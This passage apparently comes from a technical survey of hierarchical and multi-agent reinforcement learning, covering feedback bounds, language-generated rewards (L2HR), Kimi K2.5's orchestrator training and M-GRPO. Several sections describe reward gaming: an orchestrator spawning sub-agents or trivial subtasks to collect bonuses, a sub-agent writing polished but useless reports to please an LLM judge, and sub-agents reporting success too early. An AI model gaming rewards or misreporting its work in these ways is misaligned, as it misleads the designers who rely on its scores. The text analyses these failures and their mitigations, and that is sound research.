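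Idealised feedback is easier to give because the person doesn't have to keep track of a worker that is still learning. But it is biased, since the agent will carry out its plans with the worker it has. The table shows how the bound on the loss shrinks as the number of comparisons of worker behaviour, $N_l$, and of manager plans, $N_h$, grows.

| Feedback | Bound on the loss, up to constants |
|---|---|
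| Both levels, idealised | $N_l^{-1/4} + N_h^{-1/2}$ |
| Both levels, current | $N_l^{-1/2} + N_h^{-1/2}$ |
| Worker only, where this is enough | $N_l^{-1/2}$ |

With idealised feedback, the designer needs 16 times as many comparisons of the worker to halve the first term, but with current feedback only four times as many. Extra comparisons of the manager's plans don't remove the bias, because each one adds bias of its own. If comparisons of the worker already cover everything the manager needs to know, Yan and Lipton advise against collecting comparisons of the manager's plans.

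These results also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that people's choices follow a standard statistical model (Bradley–Terry–Luce), and that the agent has a fairly accurate simulator. People must also follow an instruction to give reaching the subgoal a weight of at least $2H_hH_l$, the same threshold as before. In practice, they would have to prefer a dull passage that makes the requested argument to a brilliant one that doesn't. Yan and Lipton leave open how people could learn enough about the current worker to give current feedback, and suggest that AI assistance might help.

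### Separate rewards for what to do and how to do it

People can also say what they want before training starts. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) let a person describe the desired behaviour in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into reward code. (Here the words shape the rewards, whereas in the agents with language goal spaces they are the subgoals.) The method, L2HR, writes separate code for each level:

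$$r^{\text{manager}} = r^{\text{task}} + \ell^{\text{manager}}(o^-,s,o)$$

$$r^{\text{worker}} = r^{\text{pseudo}} + \ell^{\text{worker}}(s,o,a)$$

The manager's reward is the task reward collected during subtask $o$ plus a generated term, $\ell^{\text{manager}}$. This term can depend on the previous subtask, $o^-$, so it can encode a preferred order of subtasks. The worker's reward is the ordinary pseudo-reward plus another generated term, $\ell^{\text{worker}}$, which can depend on the current subtask and so can encode how the worker should carry it out.

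L2HR trains the worker first, then the manager. The language model, GPT-4o, writes eight candidate rewards for the worker, and L2HR discards any with syntax errors or forbidden variables. It trains a worker on each remaining candidate and keeps the workers that complete enough subtasks. It then repeats the process for the manager, using the workers it kept, and returns the manager-worker pairs that earn enough task reward. These checks catch generated rewards that interfere with the task, but not ones that don't reflect what the person asked for.

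Qian and colleagues tested L2HR in three simulated settings:

- In Rescue World, an agent delivers supplies. It should finish one type before starting another, and stay out of hazardous zones while carrying something.
- In iTHOR, a household simulator, an agent moves apples and eggs to a sink. It should alternate between them and keep away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg.
- In Kitchen, an agent makes a salad and should chop the ingredients in a given order. The workers are fixed, so only the manager gets a generated reward.

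The researchers compared L2HR with agents that had no generated reward and with agents whose generated reward depended only on the state and the action. The second kind, which they call flat, still had a manager and a worker, so the comparison tests the form of the reward, not the number of levels. The table gives the percentage of policies that earned the highest possible score under the researchers' hand-written rewards.

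| Setting | Generated reward | Manager's instruction | Worker's instruction | Total, including the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | None | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rescue World | Flat | 12.5 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| Rescue World | Two-level | 76.9 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
| iTHOR | None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| iTHOR | Flat | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| iTHOR | Two-level | 87.5 | 75.0 | 62.5 |
| Kitchen | None | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
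| Kitchen | Flat | 10.0 | – | 10.0 |
| Kitchen | Two-level | 92.9 | – | 92.9 |

The flat reward couldn't express the instructions about order in Rescue World and iTHOR, because neither the state nor the action records the previous subtask. The language model often invented a variable for it, which made the code invalid. A designer could avoid this by adding the last delivered item to the state. In Kitchen, a flat reward could express the chopping order in principle, but the code had to infer from coordinates which ingredient the agent was chopping, and only one candidate did.

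The stool in iTHOR resembles the wet floor. The average score for avoiding the stool was −23.4 with no generated reward, −35.2 with the flat reward and −3.8 with the two-level reward. The flat code penalised the agent for being near the stool only at the moment it picked up or put down an egg, so it didn't learn to avoid the stool on the way. The two-level code could use the subtask to detect that the agent was on its way to an egg.

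Qian and colleagues also showed videos of the agents to 30 people, half for Rescue World and half for Kitchen, who rated how well the behaviour matched the instructions from 1 to 5. For finishing one type of supply first, the two-level agents scored 4.76 and the flat agents 2.42. For the chopping order, the scores were 4.47 and 1.70. Ratings for avoiding hazards were similar.

The percentages for the generated rewards include only the policies that completed the task, and the samples are small. For example, 69.2% fits 9 of 13 policies. All three settings are simulations with a fixed list of subtasks. The method also depends on the person mentioning what matters, since the code for iTHOR would have no basis for penalising the stool if the instructions had left it out. But people can read the generated program before training, which gives them a chance to notice the omission.

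### Sub-agents that follow prompts

Many recent systems give the manager's role to a language model, usually called an orchestrator, which passes parts of a job to other language models. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of such orchestrators, defines an agent swarm as a system in which one orchestrator plans the task, creates sub-agents at runtime, and combines their results. The sub-agents can have different roles, tools and underlying models, and can work in parallel.

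This arrangement looks like a manager with several workers, but it doesn't require reinforcement learning. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research questions, the surrounding program controls the sub-agents through prompts and rules. It changes a sub-agent's role, tools and instructions with each assignment, and turns idle sub-agents into reviewers. A sub-agent may take up to 200 turns, and the orchestrator can't send its report until the program unlocks the submission tool.

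In a prompted system, the orchestrator may still set an unhelpful subtask, and a sub-agent may misunderstand its instructions or report success too early. If the sub-agent has no reward for its subtask, these failures are not misalignment between levels, because no pseudo-reward can pull it away from the overall task. Earlier training may have given the underlying model bad habits, but those do not come from a reward set by the orchestrator.

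Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company trained its orchestrator for the role. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey, found only one industrial system in its collection, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, whose developers explicitly disclosed such training. The survey counts the sub-agents in Anthropic's Claude Code as evidence of delegation, but not of a trained orchestrator.

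### Training only the orchestrator

In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning and kept the sub-agents frozen. The sub-agents are copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their answers as observations from its environment. The team says it froze them because training both levels together can be unstable, and because the final answer is poor evidence of how well any one sub-agent did. The answer can be right even though a sub-agent made mistakes, or wrong even though most of them did well.

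The orchestrator's reward for answer $y$ to task $x$ has three parts:

$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x,y) = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, is the task reward. The team added $r_{\text{parallel}}$, a reward for creating sub-agents, because the orchestrator could otherwise settle into doing everything itself, which they call serial collapse. But the orchestrator could earn this reward by creating many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully, which they call spurious parallelism. To prevent this, they added $r_{\text{finish}}$, which depends on the share of subtasks the sub-agents finish.

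Rewarding finished subtasks doesn't fully close the loophole, because an orchestrator could hand out trivial subtasks and earn both bonuses. A manager that receives too large a share of its worker's pseudo-reward has a similar incentive to set easy subgoals. As a further safeguard, the Kimi Team reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that by the end only the task reward counts.

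They also limit the time an episode may take by counting its critical steps:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

At each stage $t$, this adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage takes 41 critical steps. Dividing the same work into parts of 20, 21 and 21 steps would reduce the count to 22. Adding ten more sub-agents would reduce the count only if they shortened the longest part.

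On tasks that involve searching many sources, the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised the item-level F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 72.8% to 79.0%. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of training the orchestrator from the benefit of having sub-agents. The survey also notes that Moonshot hasn't published enough about the data and training for others to reproduce the result. It reports that K2.5 could use up to 100 sub-agents and the later K2.6 up to 300, but treats the second figure as a product description, not evidence about training.

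The exploits in K2.5 involve the orchestrator's own bonuses. These exploits are not a case of misalignment between levels, because the sub-agents are frozen and receive no reward.

Smaller systems also train the top level on more than the final result. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) trains a supervisor on a mix of process and outcome rewards, while the sub-agents stay frozen in the main experiments. It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same problem several times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the successful ones have an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58.

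*Cognitive Kernel-Pro* (2025) adapts GRPO for a main agent that receives feedback on both subgoals and the whole task. It normalises the two separately before combining them, which should stop one from dominating just because its numbers are larger. The same problem arises when a designer adds a frequent pseudo-reward to a rare task reward.

### Training the sub-agents as well

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, trained both levels. Their main agent plans and writes the final answer, and a sub-agent searches the web and visits pages. Each has its own copy of a 30-billion-parameter language model. The main agent's reward is 0.1 for a valid format plus 0.9 for a correct answer. The sub-agent's reward is

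$$R_S = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{correct}}^{\text{main}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{expert}}$$

The middle term is the main agent's reward for a correct answer, which the sub-agent shares. The last term is a pseudo-reward from another language model, which judges how well the sub-agent carried out its subtask. An output in an invalid format receives no reward at either level.

This system can be misaligned between levels because the sub-agent has its own reward. Suppose the judge's score runs from 0 to 1. If a sub-agent writes a polished but useless report that scores 1, and the final answer is wrong, it earns 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. If its report leads to the correct answer but scores only 0.1, it earns 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.55. Training would then favour the useless report, though the useful one would earn more if the judge scored it above 0.2.

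Hong and colleagues warn that too much weight on local quality lets sub-agents optimise for measures that don't contribute to success. They add that too much weight on the final answer makes learning noisy, because a sub-agent can do well and still lose reward when the main agent fails elsewhere. They call the balance of 0.4 and 0.5 crucial, but they don't compare it with other weights in their ablations or describe a run in which a sub-agent exploited the judge.

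Another weakness of the shared term is that the main agent may call the sub-agent several times while answering one question, and every call receives the same reward for the final answer. A useless search in a successful attempt therefore gets as much of this reward as the search that found the answer. Only the judge's score distinguishes the two within that attempt.

The number of sub-agent calls also varies, which makes it hard to train on batches of a fixed size. Hong and colleagues' method, M-GRPO, runs eight attempts at each question and sets the number of sub-agent calls at eight per attempt, duplicating calls at random if there are too few and dropping some if there are too many. It then calculates advantages separately for the two levels. Training results were better with this matching than in an earlier version without it.

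They compared three systems on GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA, which test web research and tool use. Training both levels consistently did better than training only the main agent. Both earned higher rewards during training than a single agent with access to all the sub-agent's tools. The benchmark results are averages of three evaluations, not three training runs, so they don't show how much the outcome would vary if the training were repeated. The two-level system was also trained on 64 GPUs and the single agent on 32, so the comparison between them doesn't control for computing resources.

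The result doesn't contradict the Kimi Team's decision to freeze its sub-agents. The two teams used different models and tasks, and Hong and colleagues used one kind of sub-agent, assessed by a judge. Freezing a sub-agent prevents it from learning to exploit a reward, but also from improving at its job. A designer who does train it should log the judge's scores alongside the correctness of the final answers. If the scores rise but the answers don't improve, that would be a reason to suspect the judge, and the tests that replace one level at a time could then check whether the sub-agent is at fault.

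Other systems freeze the main agent and train only the sub-agent. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes a search agent whose reward is the improvement it brings to a frozen model's answers:

$$\text{Accuracy with its documents} - \text{Accuracy with ordinary retrieval}$$

For each question, the search agent earns 1 if the frozen model answers correctly with the agent's documents but not with those from ordinary retrieval, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if both sets of documents lead to the same result. In another system, the search agent earns 1 if a stronger frozen model answers correctly from the documents the agent found, and 0 otherwise.

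These rewards come from the final answer and not from a judgement of the search, so the searcher can't get more reward by producing documents that merely look good. It can still be rewarded for documents that lead the frozen model to the right answer for a bad reason, such as a page that states the answer without evidence. The searcher's skill may also depend on the model it trained with, so a designer who replaces that model should check that the searcher still helps.
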